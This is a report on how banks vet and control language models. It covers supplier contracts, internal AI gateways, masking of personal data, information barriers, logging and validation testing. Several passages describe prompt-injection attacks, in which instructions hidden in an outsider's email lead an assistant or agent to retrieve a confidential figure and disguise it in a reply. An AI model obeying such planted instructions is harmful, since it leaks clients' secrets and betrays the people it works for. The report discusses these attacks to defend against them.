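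OpenAI and Anthropic have since arrived at similar compromises. In August, OpenAI began testing a system that checks for misuse across conversations but sends the company only a narrow safety signal. Customers can keep the text on their own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it under encryption keys that the customers control. Anthropic followed with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes storing the text in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff review them.

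Anthropic says it designed its system with more than 100 customers, including a group of the security chiefs of the largest US banks, among them Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. One customer praised an arrangement with logs "in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys", though testimonials on a vendor's own site are bound to be favorable. The design addresses a real difficulty for banks, many of which cannot easily let a supplier's employees read client information.

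According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company still stored data from its most capable models for 30 days by default in November 2026. Eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work, but only for a limited time while Anthropic introduced the new system. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstated the change.

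### The supplier guidance applied to a language model

The US agencies' June 2023 guidance divides a supplier relationship into five stages: planning, due diligence, contract, monitoring and exit. The Federal Register text notes that a relationship can exist without a contract or payment. A team that relied on free ChatGPT for its work might therefore have given the bank a supplier that nobody had reviewed.

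During planning, the bank decides whether the work is critical, meaning that a failure could expose the bank to significant risk or seriously affect customers. An assistant that drafts memos would rarely be critical, but a model that helps screen payments for fraud might be.

A SOC 2 report helps with due diligence if it covers the product the bank intends to buy, but the auditors do not test whether the model's answers are true. The bank has to test that itself, on its own tasks.

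The agencies list 17 topics that a bank might negotiate in a contract. OpenAI's August 2023 terms dealt well with confidentiality and deletion but gave neither customers nor their regulators a right to inspect its work. The agencies also suggest checking whether a liability cap is in proportion to the possible loss. A cap of one year's fees often would be too low. The agencies note that banks may get better terms by negotiating as a group. The large banks' security chiefs did this in a limited way with Anthropic.

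A language model adds the most work at the monitoring stage, because suppliers often change their models and terms. A bank that approved Claude in May 2026 on the basis of zero retention would have needed a new review before using Fable 5 in June.

OpenAI's promise to delete a customer's text within 30 days covers the simple part of leaving the provider. Replacing the model can take longer because staff have to rewrite prompts and repeat the tests that supported the original approval.

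### Suppliers' own suppliers, and dependence on a few vendors

A bank's text may pass through several companies. For example, a bank might buy contract-review software that sends documents to an OpenAI model. OpenAI has stored business customers' data with Microsoft, according to its listing in Slack's app directory. For some regional requests, it also uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to decrypt traffic. The bank would have a contract only with the software vendor.

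Banks told the agencies that they had little power over such subcontractors. In the final guidance, the agencies focused on how well the supplier oversees its subcontractors and did not expect the bank to assess every one. A bank can still ask for notice of new subcontractors, forbid particular ones, and make the supplier liable for their mistakes.

Some commenters wanted more flexibility for services that only a few companies offer, such as cloud computing. The agencies refused to exempt any type of supplier. They advised banks to consider whether they depend on one provider for several activities and, if so, to report this to the board.

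The risk became real on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone, and no contract with the company could have kept the two models available during the suspension. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that both returned on 1 July.

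A bank can protect itself against losing access to one developer's models by approving models from several developers and letting staff switch between them. This helps less if a cloud company fails, because several of the approved models may run on that company's computers.

### Why two banks cut off Claude in Hong Kong

In the spring of 2026, Goldman Sachs staff in Hong Kong lost access to Claude, which they had used through the bank's internal AI platform. The Financial Times reported on 28 April that the bank had consulted Anthropic and then interpreted its contract strictly, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports* (2026). The bank concluded that employees in Hong Kong should not use any Anthropic product. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had never officially "supported" Claude there.

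In June, JPMorgan also removed Claude from the list of approved models its Hong Kong employees could select, because of the wording of Anthropic's usage terms, according to techpartner.news' *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff, FT reports* (2026). Three people confirmed the removal to the Financial Times, but only one unnamed source, who may have been one of the three, gave the reason. The bank declined to comment.

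Semafor's *JPMorgan restricts Anthropic in Hong Kong* reported instead that JPMorgan faced pressure from both Anthropic and the US government. The June order may have made the bank more careful, but it is a weaker explanation than the contract. The order covered two models and foreign nationals everywhere, while JPMorgan removed all Claude models in one city. Goldman Sachs had also acted about two months before the order.

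A contract clause bars the use of Anthropic's models in Greater China, including Hong Kong, according to a source quoted in FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* (2026). Semafor attributed Anthropic's restrictions on China to fear that Chinese companies would train their own models on Claude's answers. OpenAI's March 2023 terms had already limited use to countries and territories that it supported.

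International firms in Hong Kong had reached American models through internal networks connected to servers elsewhere. That arrangement can keep a bank's data out of Hong Kong, but it does not satisfy a term based on the user's location. Both banks had already approved Claude and built the systems to run it, but their Hong Kong staff lost access because of a clause in the supplier's terms. None of these reports attributed either decision to Hong Kong's banking supervisor, which had been helping banks test generative AI since 2024.

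## How internal AI gateways work

JPMorgan's Hong Kong staff lost access to Claude when the bank took it off a list of approved models. A bank can remove access this way when employees reach every model through a gateway, the bank's own software between its staff and the models. Every request and answer passes through the gateway, so the bank can check, route and record them in one place.

A gateway is of little use if staff can reach AI models without it. Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, said in American Banker's *Innovation of the Year* that models can enter a bank through the companies that develop them, cloud companies, ordinary business software or open-source downloads. Once a bank has chosen which channels to allow, he said, "everything else should really be shut down". This gives a bank a reason to block the public ChatGPT site even if it has its own assistant.

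Banks have described their gateways only in part, and the order of the steps varies. In a typical case, a banker named Tom, who advises on mergers, might paste this invented email from a client into the bank's assistant and ask for a summary:

> Tom, the board met last night and will go to $42 a share for Brightwater. Outside the boardroom, only Ruth Okafor and I know this. Call me on 212-555-0147, or try Ruth. Helen Marsh, Alder Foods

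### Sign-in and permissions

Tom signs in with his company account, and the gateway attaches his verified identity to the request. If a thief signs in with Tom's stolen password, every later step gives the thief Tom's permissions.

The gateway then looks up Tom's identity and lists the models, tools and documents he may use. A bank could apply a location rule at this step, such as the one that removed Claude in Hong Kong. The check fails if the list is out of date. For example, an employee who moves from mergers to trading might keep access to deal files until someone revokes it.

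Goldman Sachs's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, said in Bloomberg's *Goldman CIO Marco Argenti on the Warp-Speed Improvements in AI* (2026) that each AI session, agent or application must get "an ID or a badge". The badge carries the same restrictions that apply to the bank's other software, so a model can read only the files that its particular session has access to.

### Finding and masking personal data

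Next, the gateway scans the email for customer data and lists the passages to hide. Software can find phone numbers and email addresses by their regular formats. Names vary too much for that, so the gateway needs a list of known clients or a model trained to recognize names.

The gateway can then mask each passage by replacing it with a label. The key that links labels to real values stays inside the bank. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, describe numbered labels that help a model tell people apart. Under a scheme like theirs, the email would become:

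> PERSON-1, the board met last night and will go to $42 a share for Brightwater. Outside the boardroom, only PERSON-2 and I know this. Call me on PHONE-1, or try PERSON-3. PERSON-4, Alder Foods

The model can still follow most of this, which would be harder if every name were replaced with "redacted". But the scheme gives "Ruth Okafor" and "Ruth" different numbers because the text differs, so the model might treat one person as two.

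The masked email still reveals that Alder Foods will pay up to $42 a share for Brightwater, which is the most sensitive information in it. Masking software misses the price because it looks for personal data. To protect the price, the bank has to control who can read the text, through its vendor contract, its choice of model and its own permissions.

A good average score can hide a serious gap, even for personal data. Yashwant and colleagues tested four designs on 100 invented résumés. Combining patterns with the known name of the résumé's owner caught 88.9% of the personal details and missed only the name of the person listed as a reference, in every résumé. Adding a name-recognition model raised the score to 100%. The fastest version with this model took about 13 milliseconds, compared with about nine seconds for a typical language model's answer, so speed is a poor reason to skip this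 step. However, the résumés all had the same layout and drew on only five reference names, and client emails are less tidy.

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared detectors on tidy sentences and on messy ones with typos, abbreviations or missing punctuation. The table shows the share of each type of detail that two of the detectors found. Presidio is an open-source Microsoft tool that combines pattern matching with name recognition, and Qwen2.5-3B is a small language model.

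| Type of detail | Presidio, tidy text | Presidio, messy text | Qwen, tidy text | Qwen, messy text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person's name | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Location | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Phone number | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card number | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Social Security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |

These figures overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a partial match as a success. Even a detector that detects 95.1% of names would miss at least one of the four names in Helen Marsh's email about 18% of the time (1 − 0.951⁴), if its errors are independent.

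Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive details in *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, while the large models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77%. But a bank that sends text to an outside model for scanning exposes the data it wants to hide. It can avoid this by running a capable detector itself, at greater cost.

Detectors miss personal data and also mask harmless text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that a review of tutoring transcripts found 159 names Presidio had missed, and that 93% of the passages masked as phone numbers were not personal data. Bank documents contain at least as many numbers as math lessons. If the gateway masked the price in the email, a summary would be useless.

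The gateway can also refuse Tom's request and show him the reason. This is safer if the detector is right, but there can be many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests contain forbidden data, and the detector catches 95 of them but also flags 5% of the other 9,900. The gateway would refuse 590 requests, 495 of them harmless. After a few mistaken refusals, Tom may use a chatbot on his phone instead.

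Another option is to replace real details with realistic stand-ins, such as "Anna Cole" for "Helen Marsh", and restore the originals in the displayed answer. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that no known personal detail reached the model in 1,124 test queries, and that no stand-in remained in the displayed answers. These results are good, but they come from the system's own test set. A leftover stand-in could also be harder to notice than a leftover label such as "PERSON-4", because "Anna Cole" looks like a real client.

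### Choosing a model

The gateway receives the request, along with any sensitivity label, and picks a model to answer it. Goldman Sachs calls its version the "model gateway". Argenti told Bloomberg that it balances quality against cost, so a question about the weather might go to a cheap model on the bank's own machines. If the software misjudges a request, it may send a hard question to a weak model, or send an outside model text that should have stayed inside the firm.

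Goldman Sachs also chooses models based partly on how sensitive the material is. In Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs CIO on How the Bank Is Actually Using AI* (2025), an interview recorded in August 2024, Argenti said that the bank preferred open models such as Meta's Llama for its most secret material, because it could run them in its own environment. Alder's offer might count as such material, though Argenti did not say what the bank considered most secret. The bank kept its processors with large cloud companies rather than in its own buildings, on racks that no other customer used.

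### Searching documents without crossing barriers

A plain summary needs no search, but Tom might ask how the $42 compares with Alder's previous offer. The gateway would then use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The software has already converted each passage in the bank's approved documents into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with Tom's question and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, with their sources. It would find a note in the deal file that records an offer of $39.

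The search can return an old draft or the wrong section. JPMorgan tries to reduce such errors before it connects a data source. Waldron explained in American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* that the bank asks whether the source is authoritative, who is responsible for it, and whether it duplicates or contradicts other data. The retrieved passages may also contain names and account numbers, so a gateway that masks these in Tom's request has to mask them in the passages too.

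A more serious failure is returning a passage the user has no right to see. Deal teams learn secrets that could move share prices, and traders could profit illegally from them. Banks therefore set up information barriers between the "private side", which includes deal teams, and the "public side", which includes most traders. Suppose a bank gives its search tool a master account that can open every file. A trader asks what might move Brightwater's shares this month. The best match is Tom's deal file, and the tool returns it because it ranks passages by relevance alone.

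Before ranking anything, the search has to leave out files the trader isn't allowed to see, so that the answer is the same as if the deal file did not exist. If the system only blocked answers afterward, the trader could still guess why the assistant discusses every food company except Brightwater. Argenti told Bloomberg that someone on one side "cannot even know about the information on the other side".

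Goldman Sachs enforces its barriers where the data is stored. According to Axios' *Goldman CIO* (2026), its AI systems can reach data sources only through a data platform that controls access. This is safer than instructing a model not to disclose restricted files, because a model cannot output the contents of a file it never received.

The method still depends on accurate permissions. Someone may have mistakenly opened a salary file to the whole company years ago, with no harm done because nobody knew where to look. An assistant that searches every file a user can open will find it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 report that customers had found Microsoft's Copilot assistant could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. *Permit* (2026) notes that even with accurate permissions, a model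 can infer a secret from permitted files.

Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that a system should check the permissions of everyone involved in an exchange. If Tom asks for a draft reply to Helen Marsh, the search should use only documents that both of them may read, unless Tom explicitly approves others. This would stop the assistant from putting another client's plans into the reply. But an outside client can open almost none of a bank's files, so Tom would have to approve documents for nearly every useful draft, and he might soon start approving them without reading them.

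Training a model on internal documents makes information barriers harder to maintain, because the model's answers can reveal the contents of those documents to any user. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose limiting access to people who are allowed to read every document used in training. Under that rule, almost no one could use a model trained on both deal files and trading records. With document search, the bank can apply different permissions to each request.

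### The answer and the checks on it

The model receives Tom's request, the masked email and the note from the deal file, and returns a draft that still contains the labels. The draft may have a wrong figure or leave out an important condition. The model may also follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email or document, because it cannot reliably distinguish them from Tom's.

Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on an email assistant. An outsider's message causes the assistant to look up a confidential figure and disguise it as an innocent detail in a draft reply. The user reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it. The outsider never needs access to the user's files, because the assistant uses the user's permissions. Filters for hidden instructions catch some of these messages but can't be guaranteed to catch them all.

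The gateway then checks the draft. It can look for personal data and forbidden content, compare figures with the source passages, and replace the labels with the real names. It either passes on the finished answer or blocks it. These checks can reject good answers, and they often miss disguised secrets. They also cannot determine whether a true, properly sourced sentence is safe to send to a particular person.

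Tom finally sees the result, with links to the email and the deal file:

Alder Foods' board will pay up to $42 a share for Brightwater, $3 more than its previous offer. Outside the boardroom, only Ruth Okafor and Helen Marsh know.

The links make checking quick, but they do not prove that the model read the sources correctly, so they protect the bank only if Tom opens them. Argenti said in the 2024 Bloomberg interview that Goldman's document search returned citations and that a person always had to stay involved.

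### What the log keeps

After displaying the answer, the gateway stores a record of the exchange. Record-keeping rules are one reason, and any bank also needs a way to investigate mistakes. Executives have said little about what their banks' logs contain. A cautious bank would probably keep something like this:

| Item | Entry for Tom's request |
| --- | --- |
| User | Tom's staff number, department and side of the information barrier |
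| Time | When he sent the request and when the answer appeared |
| Original request | His question and the full email |
| Masked request | The version that went to the model |
| Key | PERSON-2 is Ruth Okafor, and so on |
| Model | Its name and version |
| Documents | The passage from the deal file and its location |
| Answer | The model's draft and the version Tom saw |
| Checks | Anything the gateway flagged, masked or refused |

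This record holds the client's secret, the names that masking removed and the key that connects them, all of which the bank took care to keep apart. Logs from the whole bank would also contain requests from both sides of the information barrier, so an engineer investigating a slow response could come across Alder's offer.

The bank could store only the masked version, as Yashwant and colleagues recommend for ordinary business systems. They warn that unmasked text spreads into application logs and the detailed traces engineers use to find faults. But a regulator may want to know which client Tom was writing about, so the bank probably needs the original too. It can give engineers the masked log and keep the original and the key in a separate store that only a few compliance staff can open. That store would still attract thieves, and the bank may have to keep it for years.

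Banks also use the record, or the live traffic, to monitor their staff. In American Banker's *Goldman Sachs staff now write a million gen AI prompts a month*, Argenti explained that Goldman's controls examine, filter and flag what employees put in their requests, as the bank does with other communications. At a million prompts a month, people can read only a small sample, so software has to choose which ones they see. *Generative AI in Financial Institution* (Saha, Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes systems that alert a supervisor to unusual behavior and can end a risky session automatically.

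### Three banks' designs

JPMorgan's LLM Suite, Goldman's GS AI platform and Wells Fargo's customer assistant, Fargo, each put the bank's software between users and outside models. They differ most in how much of the user's text reaches the model. The table summarizes how the banks' executives have described these systems.

| | LLM Suite | GS AI | Fargo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Employees | Employees | Customers |
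| Personal data | No masking step described | Software filters and flags requests | The bank removes it before calling the outside model |
| Choice of model | Employees choose among approved models | Employees can choose; the gateway can also route requests | The bank's software decides |
| Bank data | Connected after a check of each source | Available through a platform that enforces barriers | Handled by the bank's own systems |
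| Main gap in the account | How permissions work | Whether filters mask or block | How often masking fails |

LLM Suite started with the simplest design. In July 2024, *JPMorgan launches ‘research analyst’ chatbot to help staff with writing, new ideas* (Wee and Chanjaroen, 2024) reported on an internal memo about its launch in the asset and wealth management division. According to the memo, the tool contained no knowledge specific to the division. An assistant limited to its training data and what a user pastes in cannot search across an information barrier, which probably made it easier to approve. JPMorgan later connected it to systems for customer relations, personnel, trading, finance and risk, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. The bank must enforce permissions for those connections somewhere, but Waldron has not explained how in these interviews.

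He has not described any masking either. He told American Banker that banks can get comfortable with language models if the security matches that of the cloud services they already use. JPMorgan therefore probably relies on its contracts and hosting to protect client data. If Tom worked there, the model might well receive Helen Marsh's name. American Banker wrote that LLM Suite's models "are trained on proprietary JPMorganChase data". This may be a loose description of document search, since Waldron spoke of connecting data to the models and said the bank does not let outside companies train on its data.

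Goldman's gateway has the best-documented permissions. Argenti said it took almost two years to build, partly because of the information barriers. By his account, in 2024 the bank ran some open models itself but used the large commercial ones through Microsoft and Google, under controls meant to keep its data from being saved or used for training. Fortune (2025) described the models as "firewalled within Goldman", but Argenti's account implies that not all of them ran on the bank's own machines.

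Wells Fargo gives the outside model the least information. Chintan Mehta, the bank's chief information officer, described the process to VentureBeat in 2025. A local program turns a customer's speech into text. The bank's systems, including a small language model that detects personal data, then clean the text and replace sensitive details with tokens. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 receives the cleaned text and works out what the customer wants. The bank's software then restores the details and carries out the request.

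If a customer asks to send $200 from savings to Maria Lopez, for example, the model might receive a request to send $200 from savings to PERSON-1. It would identify the request as a transfer and return the amount, the account type and the label. The bank would then look up Lopez and move the money without sending her name to the model.

VentureBeat reported that no sensitive data ever reaches the model, but this claim rests on the bank's own account, and Mehta gave no error rate. Small language models and other detectors miss some sensitive details in tests, so a busy service has probably let a few through. The design still suits Fargo, because its model only has to recognize a simple request and removing names does little harm. But Tom needs a summary of the whole email, including the price, so the bank cannot hide the price from the model.

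The arrangement also makes models easier to replace. Fargo first ran on Google's PaLM 2, according to an earlier VentureBeat report. The bank built its AI platform on the assumption that no single model or cloud company would meet all its needs. Wells Fargo tellers can also use a tool to search policies and procedures, according to Google Cloud, which supplies some of the software. These documents should contain little customer data, so they need less masking than client emails.

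### When the assistant can act

Gateways become harder to design when an AI agent can send emails, change records or move money, because the bank may not be able to undo a mistake. An agent also makes many calls to models and other software for a single task, so the gateway's log grows much faster.

Masking also becomes more complicated, because an agent cannot send a payment to "ACCOUNT-1", so the system must first restore the real account number. In Fargo, the model identifies the request, and ordinary bank software fills in the details and acts. This division is sensible for simple tasks but works less well for an agent that must read a long contract and decide what to do next.

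Goldman Sachs limits what AI agents can do. Argenti told Bloomberg that an AI system can propose a change to the bank's code but cannot approve it. A more senior person has to review the change, and automated security checks follow. The bank does not use OpenClaw, an agent program that runs continuously, performs scheduled tasks and can rewrite its own instructions, but it has built some of these features into its own platform. An agent that changes its instructions may no longer behave like the version the bank tested.

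Wells Fargo has used a group of agents to reassess 15 years of archived loan documents. Mehta told VentureBeat that the agents found the files, extracted their contents, matched them with the bank's records and did calculations, and that a person reviewed the final output. That review can catch a wrong total, but it may not show that an agent opened a file it did not need.

Hidden instructions are also more dangerous when a bank's agents can take actions. Instructions hidden in an outsider's email could make Tom's agent open the deal file, copy a paragraph and send a reply. If Tom has permission for each step, a gateway that checks the steps one at a time would allow the whole sequence.

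## How firms reviewed and approved each use

A gateway lets a bank control which models its staff can reach, but the bank must also decide what staff may use each model for. The same model can shorten an email, summarize research for a financial adviser or recommend refusing a loan, and a mistake does far more harm in some of these tasks than in others. Banks that have described their procedures reviewed each use separately, even after approving the supplier and the model. They could borrow much of the method from model risk management, which US supervisors had set out in 2011 for software that calculates credit scores, trading losses and similar figures.

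### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance jointly in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC's 2017 version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, differs only in technical details. It defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". Some of the inputs may be expert opinions, but the output must be quantitative.

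A typical credit model uses a borrower's income, debts and payment history to calculate the probability of default, which it reports to a loan officer. The agencies warned that the calculation may be faulty, or that staff may use a sound model for the wrong job. They might, for example, apply a mortgage model to small-business loans.

The agencies' main remedy was "effective challenge", in which informed people with no stake in a model look for its weaknesses and have enough authority to get them fixed. Developers first state the model's purpose, justify its theory and data, and test it on ordinary and extreme inputs. People who did not build the model and will not use it then validate it. They examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design suits its purpose. In outcomes analysis, they compare its estimates with what happened. If a model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance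 of default, about 200 should default. If 350 did, the developers would have to revise the model.

After approval, the bank keeps checking that the incoming data is accurate and counts how often staff override the model, since frequent overrides suggest it needs repair. The bank also reviews each model at least once a year and keeps an inventory that lists every model's purpose, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates.

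Validators can stop a model under this system. A bank should use a model with significant faults only under tight limits, and should reject one it cannot fix. But the agencies left some room for new technology. If a bank lacks the data to validate a model before its first use, it can document the gap, tell users and managers, and rely on other controls. This provision suited language models well, because in 2023 no bank had years of results from them.

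### Where a language model fits badly

A bank would have gained little by arguing that a language model falls outside the 2011 definition because it outputs text, even though it calculates probabilities to do so. The agencies had added in a footnote that qualitative methods outside the definition still need "a rigorous control process". Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, treat generative AI applications as models and propose tests under each of the 2011 headings. They work at Wells Fargo but were giving their own views.

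Under the 2011 guidance, model development starts with a stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A credit model can only score credit, while staff who use a chatbot to draft emails can also ask it about a client's tax position. Because validators cannot test every possible question, the bank has to validate a particular use and then stop staff from using the model for anything else.

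Free text is also hard to grade, because two good summaries of a report may have few words in common and a single wrong digit can make a summary bad. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn of summaries that capture a trend but get the financial figures badly wrong. Validators may also be unable to reproduce the developers' results exactly, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

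The agencies advised banks to find out what data a supplier had used to develop its model and to judge how well that data represented their own business. Language model developers share few such details. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to check the integrity of such a large body of text, so even full disclosure would be of limited help. A bank can test only how the finished model behaves. The 2011 guidance already partly addressed this problem by advising banks to rely more on sensitivity tests and comparisons with other models when a supplier withholds its methods.

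A material change to a model calls for new validation. A bank controls the code of its own credit model, but the vendor decides when to replace a language model. Business customers can usually stay on a fixed version until the vendor retires it. The bank can also change the results itself by rewriting the instructions or adding to the documents the system searches.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that validation before launch and periodic reviews are wholly inadequate for generative AI. They propose software that monitors each model continuously, and monitoring agents run by regulators. Their argument is strong for agents that can act in seconds, because a quarterly review would come too late. However, they describe validation under the 2011 guidance as a one-time event, although the agencies told banks to continue it after launch. They also say that language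 models learn continuously, but the models banks license normally stay the same between versions. Their proposal is still a design, illustrated with a case study of market manipulation by trading agents.

### From request to withdrawal

Banks rarely publish their approval forms, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the main stages of a review. A wealth management team, for example, might want an assistant to summarize the bank's research for its advisers.

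The team first fills out an intake form. They name an owner who will be accountable for the tool and list who will use it, which documents it will process, who will see the summaries, and the worst likely mistake. A good form also lists prohibited uses. In this case, advisers may not use the tool to choose investments or send its summaries to clients without reading them first.

Specialists and a committee then review the proposal, much as they would a proposal for any other software. Some of their concerns are unrelated to accuracy, such as whether the research includes another firm's copyrighted work.

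The committee also assigns a risk tier, which sets the minimum testing and controls. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, the tier should depend on how heavily the business relies on the output, how much harm an error could do, how complex the model is, and whether the necessary controls are feasible. Harm includes financial loss, damage to customers, and trouble with regulators.

Next, the developers assemble a test set of typical requests, run them and grade the answers. Validators review the results and run their own tests. They may also check that the live system gives the same answers as the developers' copy.

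Approval usually comes with limits. A bank can give access only to advisers who have completed training, restrict the tool to summarizing, and require someone who knows the subject to review each summary before anyone acts on it. It can also display a warning next to the text. A warning is easy to add but is probably the weakest control, because people soon stop noticing it.

After launch, the bank regularly grades a sample of summaries against set thresholds. It might send the tool back for testing if more than 5% of a month's sample is faulty, and switch it off above 8%. Setting these thresholds before launch matters because advisers who depend on a tool will argue against withdrawing it.

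### Three uses in three risk tiers

Banks decide how many tiers to use and what to call them. The table shows how a bank with three tiers might class three uses of the same language model.

| Use | Tier | What an error could do | Likely conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting an internal email | Low | Confuse a colleague until the sender corrects it | Basic training; the sender reads the draft |
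| Summarizing research for an adviser | Medium | Lead a client to invest on the basis of a wrong figure | A test set, links to sources, review of each summary, regular sampling |
| Deciding a loan | High | Deny credit to a sound borrower or lend to an unsound one, perhaps thousands of times | Full validation, fairness tests, reasons the bank can defend, a human decision |

The email belongs in the low tier because the sender knows what it should say and can easily correct a mistake. But the tier depends on content as well as format. An email telling 5,000 employees how to apply a new sanctions rule is also internal, but a mistake in it could cause many violations.

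An adviser who asks for a summary may not have read the research, so errors are harder to spot, but the adviser can still check the source before speaking to the client. If the assistant sent its summaries straight to clients, the use would belong in a higher tier. Bhattacharyya and colleagues link direct exposure to customers to greater reputational risk.

A loan applicant cannot see or correct a language model's reasoning. US lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision or tell them they can request those reasons. A language model can write a plausible reason, but that reason may not be what produced the decision. Bhattacharyya and colleagues write that explaining such a model's overall behavior still needs considerable research, and that biases in its training text can lead to unfair treatment of protected groups.

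They also want developers to compare a generative model with simpler methods, to justify the added complexity. For loan decisions, a conventional credit model already does the job, gives the same answer each time and can be tested against actual defaults. A committee would therefore have good reason to bar a language model from deciding loans but let it gather research for the credit officer who does. The OCC uses similar reasoning in its November 2026 framework for examiners, which bases tiers on consequences.

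### How validators test free text

Much of the new work lies in detecting hallucinations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe three automated methods:

- A second model compares each part of a summary with the source and scores how likely the two are to contradict each other. It should notice if the source says revenue rose by 4% and the summary says it fell.
- The software repeats the request several times and compares the answers. Five different revenue figures suggest that the model is guessing.
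- A model picks out the key facts in an answer, writes a question about each one and answers these questions independently. Disagreement with the original answer suggests an error.

Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, for instance when the model misreads a table the same way every time. Scoring models make mistakes too, so people need to grade a sample to find out how far to trust the scores. If the sample shows that a scoring model misses a quarter of faulty summaries and raises no false alarms, a measured error rate of 3% means a real one of 4%.

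Validators also check whether the meaning of an answer stays the same when they replace words with synonyms, add misspellings or change the order of the retrieved passages, as it should. They try to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions or revealing personal data. They also group the test documents by subject and measure the results for each group separately to find weak spots.

These methods are a practical starting point for validators, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no results from using them on a bank's system. It is therefore unknown how many faults the full set of tests would catch.

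### How Morgan Stanley tested its assistant

Morgan Stanley's GPT-4 assistant is the best-documented case of testing before release. The bank limited the assistant to its own library from the start. It expanded the trial from 300 advisers to 1,000 before launch, according to The Decoder's *Morgan Stanley launches OpenAI chatbot for investment advice*. The assistant went live on 18 September 2023, six months after the bank announced it, with access to about 100,000 research reports and other documents. A bank representative confirmed the launch to Fortune (2023).

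OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, which quotes several of the bank's managers, describes how the bank tested generative AI. Advisers and prompt engineers, who write a model's standing instructions, graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the team used the grades to improve the instructions. The team also tested translations for clients who speak other languages. The bank tested every proposed application this way, according to OpenAI's *AI in the Enterprise*.

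Finding the right document was a separate problem. Kaitlin Elliott, who leads the bank's generative AI work, said her team reviewed questions and answers with OpenAI and asked how to change the search to make it accurate enough for the bank. Her colleague David Wu was describing the system's coverage, rather than its accuracy, when he said it went from answering 7,000 questions to "effectively" answering any question from 100,000 documents.

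Morgan Stanley also ran a fixed set of sample questions every day to check whether anything that used to work had stopped working, which software developers call regression testing. If the assistant gave the correct fee for a fund on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday, the bank would know to look for a change in the model, the documents or the search. Daily testing helps detect problems when language models change after approval, but only for questions in the set.

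The bank built test sets for different types of meeting to evaluate Debrief, a later tool that turns recorded client meetings into notes and draft emails. The bank checked whether the model captured the important follow-up tasks without introducing errors. Advisers review and edit the drafts before finalizing them.

OpenAI published this account to attract customers, and the account omits the numbers a validator would want most: how many questions the bank used, how many answers were wrong and what score the tool needed for release. It reports that more than 98% of adviser teams use the assistant, which is good evidence that advisers find it useful but weak evidence that it is accurate. A bank of this size almost certainly had independent validators, but the account does not mention them. The public record describes testing by the people building the tool and those who wanted to use it.

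### What a test result means after human review

The following numbers are illustrative. A bank draws 400 summaries at random, and expert graders find a serious fault in 12 of them, or 3%. Another 400 would probably give a slightly different count. The Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives this range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.03, n is 400 and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The result is about 1.7% to 5.2%, so the true error rate could plausibly be nearly twice the measured one.

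At a 3% fault rate, 300 out of 10,000 summaries a month would be faulty. If advisers review every summary and catch 80% of the faulty ones, 60 (0.6% of all summaries) would get through. At the top of the interval for the fault rate, about 104 would get through.

The average may also hide a high error rate in one subject. If 40 of the 400 summaries were about convertible bonds and 8 of the 12 faults were among them, the error rate would be 20% for convertible bonds and 1.1% for everything else. The committee could approve the tool for other subjects and exclude convertible bonds until the developers fixed the problem.

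A test of this size is also poor at detecting changes between versions. If the vendor's next model produced 20 faults in a fresh sample of 400, the measured rate would rise from 3% to 5%. The 95% interval for the difference would run from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 4.7 points, so the new version might be no worse. Running both versions on the same documents gives a more precise comparison.

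All this assumes that advisers really check. If they read only some of the summaries carefully and wave the rest through, the remaining error rate is:

error rate × (1 − share checked × share of faults caught when checking)

| Summaries that advisers check | Faulty summaries left | Number per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.6% | 60 |
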